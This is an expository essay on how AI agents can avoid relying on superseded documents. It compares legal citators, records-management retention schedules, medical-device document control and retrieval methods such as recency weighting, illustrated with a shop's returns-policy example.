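*Chevron*, decided in 1984, contained both a ruling on one statute and a method for reading others. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency had begun to treat a whole plant as one source instead of counting every smokestack. The Supreme Court upheld that reading and set out a two-step test. A court first asked whether the statute was clear, and if so applied it. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read it differently.

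The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still consider the agency's view. But the Court did "not call into question prior cases that relied on the *Chevron* framework". Those cases' holdings that specific agency actions are lawful, including *Chevron*'s own holding on the Clean Air Act, keep the protection that courts give to precedents about statutes. To overrule one of them, a court needs a better reason than the case's reliance on *Chevron*.

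A citator needs several entries for this one opinion:

| Earlier authority | Effect of *Loper Bright* | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The two appeals court judgments under review, on a fisheries rule | Vacated and sent back | History |
| *Chevron*, on deference to agencies | Overruled | Treatment |
| *Chevron*, on the meaning of "stationary source" | Left standing | Treatment |
| Other decisions that used *Chevron* to uphold an agency's action | Left standing | Treatment |

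A red flag on *Chevron* is correct, but a lawyer may still cite the case for its holding about smokestacks. An agent that sees only the word "overruled" would wrongly reject that citation. Seeing only the dates of *Chevron* and the decision that overruled it wouldn't help the agent either, because the overruled point and the one that still stands have the same date.

The dates would also have misled an agent before 2024. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, and someone watching only that court might have concluded that the doctrine no longer applied. But it still bound the lower courts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* notes that they went on using it to uphold agency interpretations with some regularity.

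*Loper Bright* also shows the danger of passing a negative label along a chain of citations. KeyCite puts an "Overruling Risk" icon on a case that relies on a proposition a court has since overruled in another case. This is useful because the overruling court rarely lists every decision that depended on the old rule. But federal courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times in four decades, and many of the decisions built on it survive under *Loper Bright*, the opinion that overruled it. Software that labeled them all bad law would contradict that opinion, so the icon is a reason to read the later authority.

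How much of the decisions made under *Chevron* survives is still in dispute. Nash (2025), in *Chevron Stare Decisis in a Post-Loper Bright World*, points out that nothing changes for decisions in which the court found the statute clear, because *Loper Bright* would lead to the same result. Decisions that called an agency's reading reasonable without calling it the best one are harder. Perhaps the agency may still adopt any reasonable reading, or perhaps it is limited to the reading the court upheld, the best reading, or any reasonable reading between the two. Nash thinks it unlikely that the Court meant to lock the agency into the reading already upheld.

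The Harvard Law Review's *How Much of the Regulatory State is Safe Post–Loper Bright?* describes how appeals courts divided over this within months. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept an immigration board's reading of one phrase because it had upheld that reading under *Chevron* in 2019. The board had changed its reading of another phrase since the court deferred to it in 2009, so the court examined the new reading afresh. The Sixth Circuit gave agencies more room. It let the government require family-planning projects with certain federal funding to offer abortion counselling, relying partly on a 1991 decision in which the Supreme Court had deferred to a federal rule that barred them from offering it. A dissenting judge objected that the 1991 decision had never approved this requirement.

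The label "still good law" is too simple for these older decisions. An adequate label would have to name the circuit and the agency action that the court upheld, and note that judges disagree about the rest.

### What an agent could copy

The most useful feature to copy is the link from the new document to the old one. When the shop publishes its 60-day policy, the publishing form can include a field for the document that the new policy changes. Software then attaches a label recording the change to every passage of the 30-day policy, like Shepard's sticker. A search that finds the old text also finds the label, even if the new policy isn't among the results.

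The label should be graded, because "replaced", "amended in part", "under review" and "disputed" call for different behaviour. It should also state its scope. The old policy's label might read "return period replaced, for purchases from 1 April, all countries", which would not affect the paragraph on damaged goods or purchases made before April. Finally, the label should link to the authority that justifies it. Westlaw shows the most negative treatment at the top of a case with a link to the later document, and *Shepard's* displays the passage that most influenced the signal. An agent with such a link can read the new policy before it refuses a refund.

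Links can also help with decisions saved in an agent's memory. If each decision links to the rule behind it, software can find all the decisions that relied on a rule when somebody revokes it. After *Loper Bright*, the sensible response is to mark them for review. If the agent correctly refused a refund in February under a rule that was later revoked, the refund stays refused, but the agent should not use that decision as a model in May.

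### Gaps, delays, and labels that people take as verdicts

A citator can include only what somebody has noticed. Linn marked a case as overruled only if the later court used that word, and *Shepard's* adopted a similar policy. Under that policy, Ogden found in 1993, *Shepard's* still did not describe *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, as overruled. *Shepard's* now uses "abrogated by" for a decision that a court has overruled in effect without saying so, but an editor has to notice that this has happened. For rules that expire, a stored end date works much better than a link.

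Editors also need time to read new decisions. The Canadian version of KeyCite shows a yellow flag when a new treatment has arrived but no editor has analysed it yet. An agent's library could similarly put a provisional warning on any policy that a newly added document mentions.

Shepard's early stickers left out any analysis of how later cases treated a decision, and Ogden suggests that the cost of editors may have been one reason. Today, Thomson Reuters offers the Overruling Risk icon only with certain versions of Westlaw, so an agent can use it only if its owner has bought one of them. Nobody sells a citator for a company's internal policies. Making one should be much cheaper than covering American case law, at least for policies with a formal issuer, because the issuer usually knows what each new policy replaces.

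Even a complete and up-to-date citator can mislead someone who reads only the colour. Kirschenfeld cites anecdotal evidence that lawyers accept publishers' claims to "validate" cases largely without question, although labels can be wrong. LexisNexis advises that some issues in a case with a red signal may still be valid and that the reader should investigate further. An agent that receives the word "red" without the link cannot investigate further.

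A missing flag is just as easy to misread. In the LexisNexis comparison, 77.3% of the cases had no KeyCite flag. Later courts might have approved any one of these decisions, never mentioned it, or overruled it in an opinion that an editor had not yet processed.

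## The records-management view, which takes superseded documents out of use and keeps some as evidence

Records managers take a superseded document away from the people who work with it and keep a copy elsewhere as evidence. Databases and citators instead leave the old text where an agent can find it, so they protect the agent only if software applies the date condition to every search, or if the agent sees the label and interprets it correctly.

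A shop assistant whose binder holds only the current 60-day returns policy can't apply the old 30-day one by mistake, even if she never heard that the policy changed. Likewise, if an agent's library contains no passage from the 30-day policy, it doesn't matter how similar the two texts are or how well the model can tell which is current. The archive keeps the old policy with its date and signature, so the shop can prove in a dispute what it promised customers in March.

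### What a retention schedule decides

A *retention schedule* is an approved list of how long an organisation keeps each class of record and what it does with the record afterwards (its *disposition*). The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) approves federal agencies' schedules and issues General Records Schedules (GRS) for records that many agencies have in common, such as personnel files. NARA's *GRS Transmittal No. 8* (1998) estimates that such records make up a third of all the records that agencies create. NARA also has a schedule for its own offices.

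Schedules divide records into *temporary* ones, which the agency eventually destroys, and *permanent* ones, which go to the National Archives (NARA). The retention period often runs from the *cut-off*, when staff close a file. For routine correspondence, this usually happens once a year. For a directive, such as an internal rule, it happens when the directive is replaced or cancelled. Under NARA's 1987 schedule, the responsible office then holds the case file for five years, sends it to a records centre, and offers it to the Archives when it is 20 years old. The file contains the directive and the comments and memos behind it, so a later reader can see why the rule took the form it did.

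That case file holds the *official copy*, which one designated office keeps as evidence. Other offices hold *reference copies* for convenience, with the instruction to destroy them when they are superseded, obsolete or no longer needed. In the 2008 version of its schedule for general administration, NARA (2008) gives three different instructions that take effect when a new emergency plan replaces an old one:

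| Record | Disposition |
|---|---|
| Case file with the plan and its background papers | Destroy three years after the new plan comes out |
| Reference copies of the plan | Destroy when superseded or obsolete |
| Agency-wide reports on tests of the plan | Permanent: cut off when the plan is superseded, transfer to the Archives in ten-year blocks when 15 years old |

The test reports outlast the plan's case file because a record's value as evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone still follows it.

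Old documents can stay in the working files if they are still in effect. NARA keeps a folder of letters that authorise named employees to sign time sheets, certify invoices and so on. Staff close the folder every year, "bringing forward documents still in effect", and destroy the rest a year later. A seven-year-old authorisation that still applies therefore stays in the current folder. Software that deleted each item in an agent's memory after a year would lose that authorisation, along with the shop's ten-year-old rule on gift cards.

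In records-management terms, an agent's library is a set of reference copies. The shop's head office keeps the signed 30-day policy, and the library needs only the documents the agent should follow.

### Holds stop destruction, not withdrawal

A *legal hold* is an instruction to stop destroying records that may matter to a lawsuit, an investigation or an audit. It overrides the retention schedule until the organisation lifts it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) similarly lets US federal agencies keep records temporarily beyond their normal retention period, including while a revised schedule awaits approval.

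A document under a hold can still be taken out of use. If a customer sues over a refund that the shop refused in February, the shop must preserve the 30-day policy, but it can keep it in the archive. If a designer implements the hold by freezing the agent's whole library, the agent could still retrieve the old rule until the case ends. The hold should also cover the agent's logs, since the dispute may depend on which passage the agent retrieved.

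### A cover sheet and a stamp

Retention schedules themselves go out of date. NARA can't simply delete an old one, because it shows whether an agency had permission at the time to destroy the records it destroyed.

NARA (2025) has placed a 23-page cover sheet on the 1987 records schedule for its own offices, headed "Some items superseded or obsolete" and "Accurate as of 09/29/2025". The sheet gives the status of every item. The items on directives are still active after 38 years. Item 108, on the papers of the Archivist, the agency's head, is inactive, and the sheet gives the number of the 2013 schedule that superseded it. Many other items never applied because someone crossed them out before NARA approved the schedule. NARA makes users responsible for checking that items listed as active still are.

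The "accurate as of" date shows when the sheet was last checked, which a bitemporal record does not show. An agent that reads the sheet in December 2026 can limit its own check to the fourteen months since the last check.

NARA instead put the word "SUPERSEDED" on every page of its general schedules of December 1998. This stamp works better than a cover sheet when retrieval software cuts documents into passages, because most passages from the 1998 file will include it, while a passage from the 1987 schedule will include nothing from the cover sheet in front of it. However, the stamp can't show, as the cover sheet does, that some items are still in force or what replaced the others. A designer can get both advantages by copying each item's line from the cover sheet into the passage about that item.

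The status of individual items mattered while NARA rewrote the general schedules over five years. By September 2016, new schedules had superseded 39% of the old items, and annotations on the old schedules showed which ones, according to NARA's *Records Management; General Records Schedule (GRS); GRS Transmittal 26* (2016). NARA's *Records Management; General Records Schedule (GRS); GRS Transmittal 28* (2017) reported that the share had reached 92% by July 2017. Anyone who threw out the old schedules then would have lost the 8% of items not yet replaced.

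Even NARA has not removed every outdated copy from its website. A chapter of its own schedule there (NARA, 2008) is dated 31 October 2008, although it includes the 2013 change to item 108. Its instruction for item 110, on routine administrative files, is still to destroy most records after two years, and it cites the 1987 schedule as authority. The cover sheet lists that authority as inactive, superseded by a schedule from 2020. An agent that found only the web page could give a records officer an instruction that NARA no longer allows.

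Sometimes it is unclear whether a rule is still in force. In October 1997 a federal court declared GRS 20, the general schedule for electronic records, "null and void", and the government appealed. The court barred the Archivist from stating that GRS 20 currently authorised the disposal of records, but allowed him to state that agencies could continue their existing disposal practices for the time being. When NARA sent out its updated schedules in 1998, it left out GRS 20 and explained the position in the covering letter. An agent's library needs a similar notice when a rule is in dispute, because either including the rule without comment or removing it would mislead the agent.

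### Obsolete documents in quality management

Manufacturers have a similar practice called *document control*, which ensures that staff work from the current version of a procedure or drawing. For medical devices, the US rule was section 820.40 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), which required that obsolete documents be "promptly removed from all points of use or otherwise prevented from unintended use". Manufacturers also had to record which documents each change affected, who approved the change and when it took effect.

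The phrase "unintended use" allows for deliberate use. If a pump made in 2019 fails in 2026, the investigator needs the 2019 assembly procedure. MDSAP's *Witnessed Audit Assessment and Performance Checklist*, from an audit programme that device regulators share, therefore includes the requirement that the manufacturer keep at least one obsolete copy of each controlled document for the lifetime of the device, and for no less than two years after the product's release. University of Technology, Iraq's *Document Controls of Medical Device* (2025), a lecture on the international standard ISO 13485, teaches the practice of collecting and destroying the remaining copies.

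ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, is less explicit. The clause that the Aviation Suppliers Association quotes from the 2015 edition requires organisations to control changes, retention and disposition, but does not mention obsolete documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Control of documents* does include preventing the unintended use of obsolete documents in its list of controls. ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 in September 2026. LRQA's *ISO 9001 publication date confirmed* anticipates a three-year transition, so many firms will have good reason to keep using the 2015 edition until about September 2029.

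Section 820.40 is itself now obsolete and contains only the word "Reserved" in the current text of the regulation, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have instead had to comply with ISO 13485:2016, which covers document control in clause 4.2.4. An agent would be wrong to cite 820.40 to a manufacturer today, but it would be a worse mistake to infer from the empty section that the duty has ended.

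The replacement also shows that a citation is a poor way to identify the document to withdraw. The old and new regulations both occupy Part 820, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) uses different names for them wherever possible. Clause 4.2.4 of ISO 13485 has also changed subject, having covered the control of records in the 2003 edition, according to a comparison in RAPS's *Setting up a Quality Management System*. An instruction to delete "Part 820" or "clause 4.2.4" could remove the wrong text, so each version needs its own identifier.

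A new edition does not always make the old one obsolete. US law refers specifically to the 2016 edition of ISO 13485. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) explains that if ISO revises the standard, the agency will assess the changes and, if appropriate, amend its regulation through rulemaking. Until then, the 2016 edition remains the law for American manufacturers. It should therefore stay in use in a compliance agent's library until the FDA changes the rule, even if ISO publishes a successor earlier.

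### Copies that outlive the withdrawn document

Document control separates controlled copies, which someone commits to replacing, from uncontrolled ones, which nobody tracks. MDSAP (2018) marks its policy on audit reports "Uncontrolled when printed" and gives an address for the current version. Computers added copies that people forgot they had. In 1998 NARA had to create a new disposal item for e-mail and word-processing files left in personal and shared directories after staff filed the official copy.

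Agents produce many more of these leftovers. When the shop withdraws its 30-day policy, deleting the file may leave all of the following in place:

| Surviving copy | How it arises | What the withdrawal must do |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and vectors in search indexes | Software cuts up and converts the file | Delete every passage that has the file's identifier |
| Summaries and lists of common questions | A person or model condenses several documents | Rebuild them from the documents still in force |
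| Cached answers and search results | The application saves them to avoid repeating work | Clear them once the indexes and summaries are clean |
| Stored memories and past decisions | The agent records what it read or did | Find those that rely on the policy, then remove them or mark them for review |
| Text in a running session | The agent read the policy earlier in the task | Make the agent look up the policy again before it acts |
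| Standing instructions and tool settings | A developer typed "30 days" into the agent's prompt or the refund software | Edit and test them |
| Other agents' and suppliers' libraries | Somebody exported the file | Notify each recipient and ask for confirmation |
| Backups | Software copies the system overnight | Repeat the withdrawal after restoring one |

The shop should withdraw the old policy from the source first, then from the index, and then from the cached answers. If it clears the cached answers first, the next customer's question may fill the cache again from an index that still contains the old policy. The replacement should be ready before the shop removes the old policy. Otherwise the agent finds nothing for a while and may answer from its training.

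The simplest way to find every copy of a source is to attach its identifier and version to everything that software derives from it, so that one search finds the passages, summaries and memories. Summaries are harder to handle, because a model may have combined four policies in one paragraph without noting which sentence came from which. If one policy is superseded, deleting the paragraph would also remove the text about the three that still apply.

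A withdrawn document should leave a notice behind. If a customer quotes the 30-day policy from an old receipt, an agent with no record of it may deny that it existed. In NARA's 2008 schedule, item 207 reads "Reserved (withdrawn by CHGE 5)", which confirms that an item existed and identifies the change that removed it. Section 820.40 reads only "Reserved", which is less helpful. The shop's notice could give the withdrawal date and link to the new policy without repeating the old rule.

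### Past purchases, lost evidence and changes nobody records

Removing a policy on the day its replacement takes effect can produce wrong answers about earlier events. In April, an agent with only the new policy in its library may promise 60 days to the customer who bought on 20 March and is entitled to only 30.

One remedy is to put the rule for old cases into the new document. NARA's 1998 schedule does this for the service record cards of former employees, so agencies don't need an older schedule to deal with the older cards. Agencies keep a card for 60 years after the employee's earliest personnel action if the employee left by the end of 1947, and for three years after departure if the employee left later. The shop's new policy could likewise state that 30 days applies to purchases before 1 April. If the old rules are too long to repeat, the shop can move them to a separate collection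 that the agent searches only after establishing the purchase date.

A new document should state whether it applies to records created under the old one, even if the answer seems obvious, because authorities choose differently. NARA's rewritten general schedules apply "retrospectively and day-forward", according to its *Federal Records Management*, so the new retention periods cover records that agencies created under the old schedules. An agent that assumed every record keeps the rule in force when it was created would be wrong about these records.

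Another worry is that withdrawal destroys evidence. Records managers can reply that they destroy reference copies and keep the official one for as long as its schedule requires. This reply is weaker for agents, because the official copy proves what the policy was but not what the agent read. The index may have held a damaged passage, or the agent may have relied on a summary that left out an exception. According to NARA's 1998 introduction, more than one copy of a document can count as a record if different offices use it for different functions. On that reasoning, the passage that an agent retrieved before refusing a refund belongs in the file on that refund, with its own retention period.

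Records management doesn't aim to keep everything forever, either. NARA's 1998 schedule sets the retention period for an official job description at only two years after a new one replaces it, and NARA's finance staff overwrite a spreadsheet of authorised posts whenever the posts change. In each case, somebody has decided how long the evidence is worth keeping, and an agent's designer has to make the same decision about logs and old policies.

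The most serious weakness is that the instruction "destroy when superseded" has no effect until someone records that a document has been superseded. NARA's 2014 regulations reduced this risk by requiring an agency that proposed a revised schedule to list the items it would supersede. Staff then have to tell others about the change. In 1998, agencies had six months to circulate changes to the general schedules, during which some offices could still be following the old ones. When a new general schedule replaces an old one, the federal records centres automatically update the codes on the boxes they store. But when it replaces an agency's own schedule, NARA says, the agency has to notify the centres.

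Open-ended instructions are also difficult to automate. Records software needs fixed cut-offs and periods, according to a question in one of NARA's guides, and "when no longer needed" gives neither. NARA lets agencies choose fixed periods within the limits of such an instruction. That makes the software work, but a fixed period doesn't show whether a new policy has contradicted an old one.

A library could adopt the default used for the yearly folder of signing authorisations, where a document leaves the folder unless someone confirms that it is still in effect. An unrecorded change can then do harm for a year at most, provided that the person who confirms the document actually checks it. However, valid rules will sometimes drop out because nobody confirmed them. Without the shop's gift-card rule, an agent might have to ask a manager. Without a rule that forbids deleting backups, an agent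 could assume that deleting them is allowed, so prohibitions of that kind should stay in the library until somebody with authority withdraws them.

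## The retrieval view, which ranks newer sources higher and lets the model judge the rest

A records manager can withdraw the 30-day returns policy only after someone has recorded that the 60-day policy replaced it, and editors of databases and citators need the same kind of record. Retrieval researchers mostly work on collections without such records, so they rely on what the files already contain, usually a date and some clues in the text.

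Much of what a company's agent reads, such as wiki pages, emails and meeting notes, is like this, and the company is unlikely to hire an editor to date it all. Some facts also change faster than an editor could keep up with. A weather service may revise its forecast for a given day several times, and each new version makes the previous one obsolete.

A capable model can also often infer which source is current from the text itself. If the new returns policy is marked "version 3", or mentions that it replaces last year's, a model that sees both policies can identify the current one. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues asked models why the search results for a question disagreed. Deleting every date did not significantly change the models' accuracy. The models seemed to identify outdated pages from conflicting values and from phrases such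 as "former" or "as of". Dates can also help a great deal. In *StaleBench* (2026), Murshed showed one model the year of each statement, and its accuracy on changed facts rose from 55.8% to 95.9%.

This approach also keeps the old text searchable, so the agent can still find the 30-day rule for a customer who bought in March.

### A bonus for new documents

*Recency weighting* adds a bonus to each document's similarity score, and the bonus shrinks as the document ages. Grofsky (2025), in *Solving Freshness in RAG*, uses the formula

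score = α · cos(q, d) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(a/h),

where cos(q, d) is the similarity between question and document, a is the document's age in days, and h is the half-life, the number of days in which the bonus halves. The weight α sets the balance between similarity and newness. Grofsky's defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14, so a document gets a bonus of 0.3 on its first day, 0.15 after two weeks and 0.075 after four. The software rescores only the documents that similarity search has already found, which keeps out most new documents on other subjects.

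Suppose that a customer who bought a coat on 2 April asks on 12 April how long she has to return it. Another customer asks whether gift cards expire. The shop's ten-year-old rule says that they don't, but two weeks ago an employee saved a draft that would make them expire after a year, and nobody has approved it. With invented but plausible similarities, the scores are:

| Document | Similarity | Age | 0.7 × similarity | Bonus | Score |
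|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day policy, replaced | 0.82 | 407 days | 0.574 | 0.000 | 0.574 |
| 60-day policy, in force | 0.80 | 42 days | 0.560 | 0.038 | 0.598 |
| Gift-card rule, in force | 0.85 | 10 years | 0.595 | 0.000 | 0.595 |
| Gift-card draft, never approved | 0.70 | 14 days | 0.490 | 0.150 | 0.640 |

The weighting puts the right returns policy first, although the old one is slightly more similar to the question. It also puts the draft above the gift-card rule, although the draft is much less similar. The bonus depends only on age, so a rule that has been replaced gets the same bonus as a rule of the same age that never needed changing.

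The correct result doesn't last, either. By 2 May, the bonus for the 60-day policy has fallen below 0.014, and the 30-day policy ranks first again. A half-life of one year would delay this until more than three years after publication, and Grofsky recommends longer half-lives for stable collections such as technical documentation. But the longer half-life also increases the draft's lead over the gift-card rule from 0.045 to 0.187. Keeping the 14-day half-life and raising α to 0.8 gets both questions right on 12 April, but ten days later the 30-day policy ranks first again.

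Grofsky tested the formula on cybersecurity data, using twelve weeks of synthetic logs and a public dataset of 849,579 logon and logoff events. The measure was the share of queries for which at least one of the newest relevant records reached the top ten. Recency weighting scored a perfect 1.00 on both datasets, while similarity alone scored 0.00. With α at 0.9 or above, the score fell to 0.667. Grofsky acknowledges that a perfect score can mean the test was too simple. A high score was likely because the formula favors newer records and the measure counts the newest ones. A logon event also doesn't replace the one before it, so the result has little bearing on whether the method can find the rule in force.

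In the same paper, Grofsky tried to detect how topics change. Software grouped each week's records into clusters, matched them with the previous week's, and labelled each topic as growing, decaying or drifting to a new subject. It flagged all the major changes that Grofsky had scripted into the synthetic logs, but rarely labelled them correctly. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.08. Grofsky chose a simple clustering method with known weaknesses as a baseline, so better methods may do well.

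Murshed's test is closer to the shop's problem. It uses 468 real facts that changed at least once, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity alone ranked the current version first for 46.4% of them, and recency weighting did so for 78.4%. A simpler rule, which takes the two most similar statements and puts the newer one first, reached 92.5%, but only 53.3% on facts with three or more versions, because the current version may not be among the two. The rule could sort a larger pool by date, but *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that this can sacrifice relevance. In Murshed's main test, the newest statement was always the true one, so the test included nothing like the gift-card draft.

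### Comparing versions of the same fact

Recency weighting compares the gift-card rule's age with that of every other document the search finds. Comparing a document only with other versions of itself would be better. Xu describes VersionRAG, which links the versions of each document in a graph and uses the links in its search. It answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

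Cao, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Re3*, compare versions of single facts, which works even when nobody has linked the documents. Their system has two parts. The first is an encoder that combines a text's date with its meaning. A small model extracts the year, month and day from the question and from each document, and leaves blank whatever is missing. "May 2024" has no day, and "the 1990s" becomes 1995 with no month or day. A neural network converts the date into a vector, placing the months on a circle so that December is next to January. Another network uses this vector to calculate two lists of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the ordinary embedding:

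e_final = (1 + αγ) ⊙ e_meaning + β.

Here ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and α is a strength the system learns in training (unrelated to Grofsky's α). The date can therefore stretch some dimensions of the meaning and shift others. Training includes documents that match a question in everything but the date, such as New York's weather on 19 November for a question about 20 November, and the encoder learns to place these further from the question.

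The second part is a filter for conflicting documents. A language model reads all the retrieved documents together and extracts facts in the form (shop, return period, 60 days). Software then groups facts with the same subject and relation. If their values differ, it picks the value with the latest publication date. It gives each document +1 for supporting that value, −1 for supporting a different one, and 0 otherwise, then removes any document with a negative score. In one example, a document from August 2024 gave a film a 20% rating on a review site, and one from September gave it 17%. The filter removed the August document and kept a third document about something else. It would likewise keep the gift-card rule, however old, as long as no newer document contradicts it.

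Across six datasets, Re3 was on average 9.7% more accurate than the strongest alternatives. On weather forecasts it reached 87.3%, compared with 69.8% for the best alternative and 42.4% for TempRetrieval, another method that builds dates into embeddings. In Cao and colleagues' breakdown, most of the forecast gain came from the encoder, which alone raised accuracy from 49.8% to 84.5%. The filter added another 2.8 points, though they present the forecast result as evidence for the filter.

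The encoder is less useful when a question contains no date, such as "How long do I have to return a coat?" One of the six datasets, HoH, consists of questions like this. On HoH, the encoder made no difference, and the filter raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.4%.

Re3 assumes that the latest record is correct and that publication dates are reliable. This is reasonable for forecasts from a single weather service. Lawyers have a similar maxim that a later law prevails over an earlier one, but it applies only when both are laws. The gift-card draft is newer than the rule and contradicts it, so Re3's filter would remove the rule. Recency weighting is less harmful because a rule ranked second can still reach the prompt. Cao and colleagues exclude false or unreliable new documents from their scope. They also say that the filter is unsuitable for questions about the past, such as those about a purchase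 made under the old policy.

### Settling a conflict while writing the answer

Other methods keep the retrieved documents and handle conflicts between them when the model writes its answer. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into Conflicts* that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. If sources give different numbers of people who have been on the International Space Station, the model should prefer the recent ones, because the number has changed. Being newer is not a reason to prefer a source when the disagreement is about a contested opinion.

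Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, turn this idea into a procedure. With five retrieved documents there are ten pairs, and a small classifier checks each pair for a conflict. If the classifier is less than 70% confident, a language model decides. The system then handles each type of conflict differently:

| Type | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Two sources give different dates for the same event | Scores the sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and prefers the highest |
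| Temporal | A 2010 guideline recommends 400 units of vitamin D and a 2020 guideline recommends 600–800 | Prefers the newest source and mentions the change |
| Opinion | Two reviewers disagree about a film | Presents all the views with their sources |

On a test set with artificially inserted conflicts, the system detected conflicts with an F1 of 88.7% and chose the right label 74.3% of the time. Across three test sets, its share of correct answers was 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that classifies conflicts and treated every conflict as factual, correct answers on the artificial set fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The full system was right on 72.1% of the temporal conflicts.

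How the system labels a conflict determines whether authority counts. Suppose the agent retrieves the 60-day policy and the chat message "I think it's 90 now". If the system labels the conflict factual, the policy's greater authority can outweigh the message's newness. If it labels the conflict temporal, the agent follows the newest source and promises 90 days. The word "now" makes the temporal label an easy mistake.

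Such mistakes are still common with newer models. Khatri and colleagues gave models real search results and five labels to choose from. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 70.0% of the time, and eleven cheaper models built for quick classification scored between 50.0% and 67.0%. Labels from an older Gemini model raised the final answers' scores by 3.7 points with one automated judge, but not significantly with a second.

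Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, intervene in the choice of each word. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a score. Their method calculates these scores with all the documents in the prompt, and again with each document alone. It then measures two kinds of confidence in each document. The first is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the document contains enough information to answer the question. The second is how strongly the model favours a few next tokens when it reads only that document. The sum of the two is the document's confidence s, and the final token scores are

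z = z_all + ε (z_best − z_worst), with ε = min(1, s_best − s_worst),

where "best" and "worst" are the documents with the highest and lowest s. Tokens that the best document favours become more likely, and tokens that the worst one favours become less likely.

To test this, Li and colleagues built DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented company facts that no model could know from training. Each question comes with one correct document, one with a wrong figure, one stale document and two irrelevant ones. The stale document is between six months and three years old and presents its figure as current. It has no label such as "outdated", so only its date and the earlier period that the figure refers to show its age. Qwen3.5-9B answered 21.5% of the questions correctly with the new method and 17.8% without it. With ten documents per question, accuracy fell to 13.0% and 10.6% respectively.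 The method performed best in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and number of documents.

These low scores are weak evidence about whether models can use dates, because DRQA keeps each document's date in metadata that the model never receives. In the ten-document version, at least 786 of the 1,136 stale documents give their date in the text, but none of the correct ones do. The model's input therefore often included a stale document's date but no date for the correct document to compare it with.

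There is also little reason to expect the method to favour current sources, because neither kind of confidence depends on a document's date or issuer. The 30-day policy answers the customer's question as completely as the 60-day one. The gain may come mainly from giving less weight to the irrelevant documents. Li and colleagues note that DRQA does not cover conflicts of authority, such as a draft slide deck that contradicts a report approved by the finance department.

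### Where the dates come from

Most of these methods need a date for every document, but many files don't state one clearly. *Automatic Document Validity Dating in RAG Systems*, a guide from the software vendor Unique, describes a common solution. Unique's platform gives each file a "validAsOf" date, which it takes from the file name if possible. For example, "policy-update-20240315.docx" is marked valid as of 15 March 2024. If the name contains no date, as with "meeting-notes.txt", the platform uses the date the file was created there, or the current time as a last resort.

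A date in a file name may be the day of a meeting, a draft or a signature. The second option is riskier, because it normally dates an old document to the day somebody uploaded it. Suppose the shop moves its files to a new platform on 5 May. The new 60-day policy keeps the date in its file name, 1 March. The old 30-day policy is called "returns.docx", which contains no date, so it is dated 5 May. A week later, Grofsky's formula gives the 30-day policy 0.79 and the 60-day policy 0.57, and Re3's filter would remove the 60-day policy.

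Murshed measured the effect of wrong dates by shuffling them among the statements. The rule that puts the newer of two statements first fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, and recency weighting fell from 78.4% to 45.1%. Both were then about as good as ranking by similarity alone.

A page's date can also change without any real change to its content. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that correcting a typo can reset the "last updated" date. When they put artificial dates on passages, all seven models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, moved the apparently newer ones up the ranking, and one passage shifted by 95 places.

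Even a correct publication date can mislead. Throughout March, the 60-day policy is the shop's newest but does not yet apply, and the model can detect this only if the retrieved passage includes the date the policy takes effect. For questions about the past, Grofsky restricts the search to documents that existed on the date being asked about. This doesn't help with a purchase made on 20 March, because both policies existed by then.

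## Whether dates alone are enough

Retrieval researchers expect a capable model to use dates and clues in the text to work out which returns policy is current. The other three fields expect someone to state when a source stopped applying. A company could skip that work if dates and a model's judgement were enough.

Whether dates alone are enough depends largely on what the agent has retrieved. If it has both returns policies, their dates show which is newer. If it has only the 30-day policy, the date shows how old that policy is, but not whether the shop has replaced it.

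### When both versions reach the model

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested what happens when an outdated passage appears beside the current one. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and collected 3.7 million pairs of sentences that editors had changed. Most edits don't alter a fact, so they used software to remove spelling corrections and similar changes, and a small language model to pick out the factual ones. A larger model then wrote a question for each, 96,124 in total, with the old and new answers. For example, the answer to "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" changed from Lord de Mauley to Lord Ashton of Hyde.

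In line with the retrieval view, the prompts included today's date, each document's last-modified date, and an instruction to answer from the most up-to-date information. Each prompt in the comparison below contained one current passage and either two irrelevant passages or one irrelevant and one outdated passage.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
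|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 67% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 78% | 4% | 15% |

In the remaining cases, the model said it was unsure. The order of the passages also affected the answers, which it would not have done if the models had chosen by date. With only the current and the outdated passage in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the newer passage second, answering 70% correctly compared with 42% when it came first.

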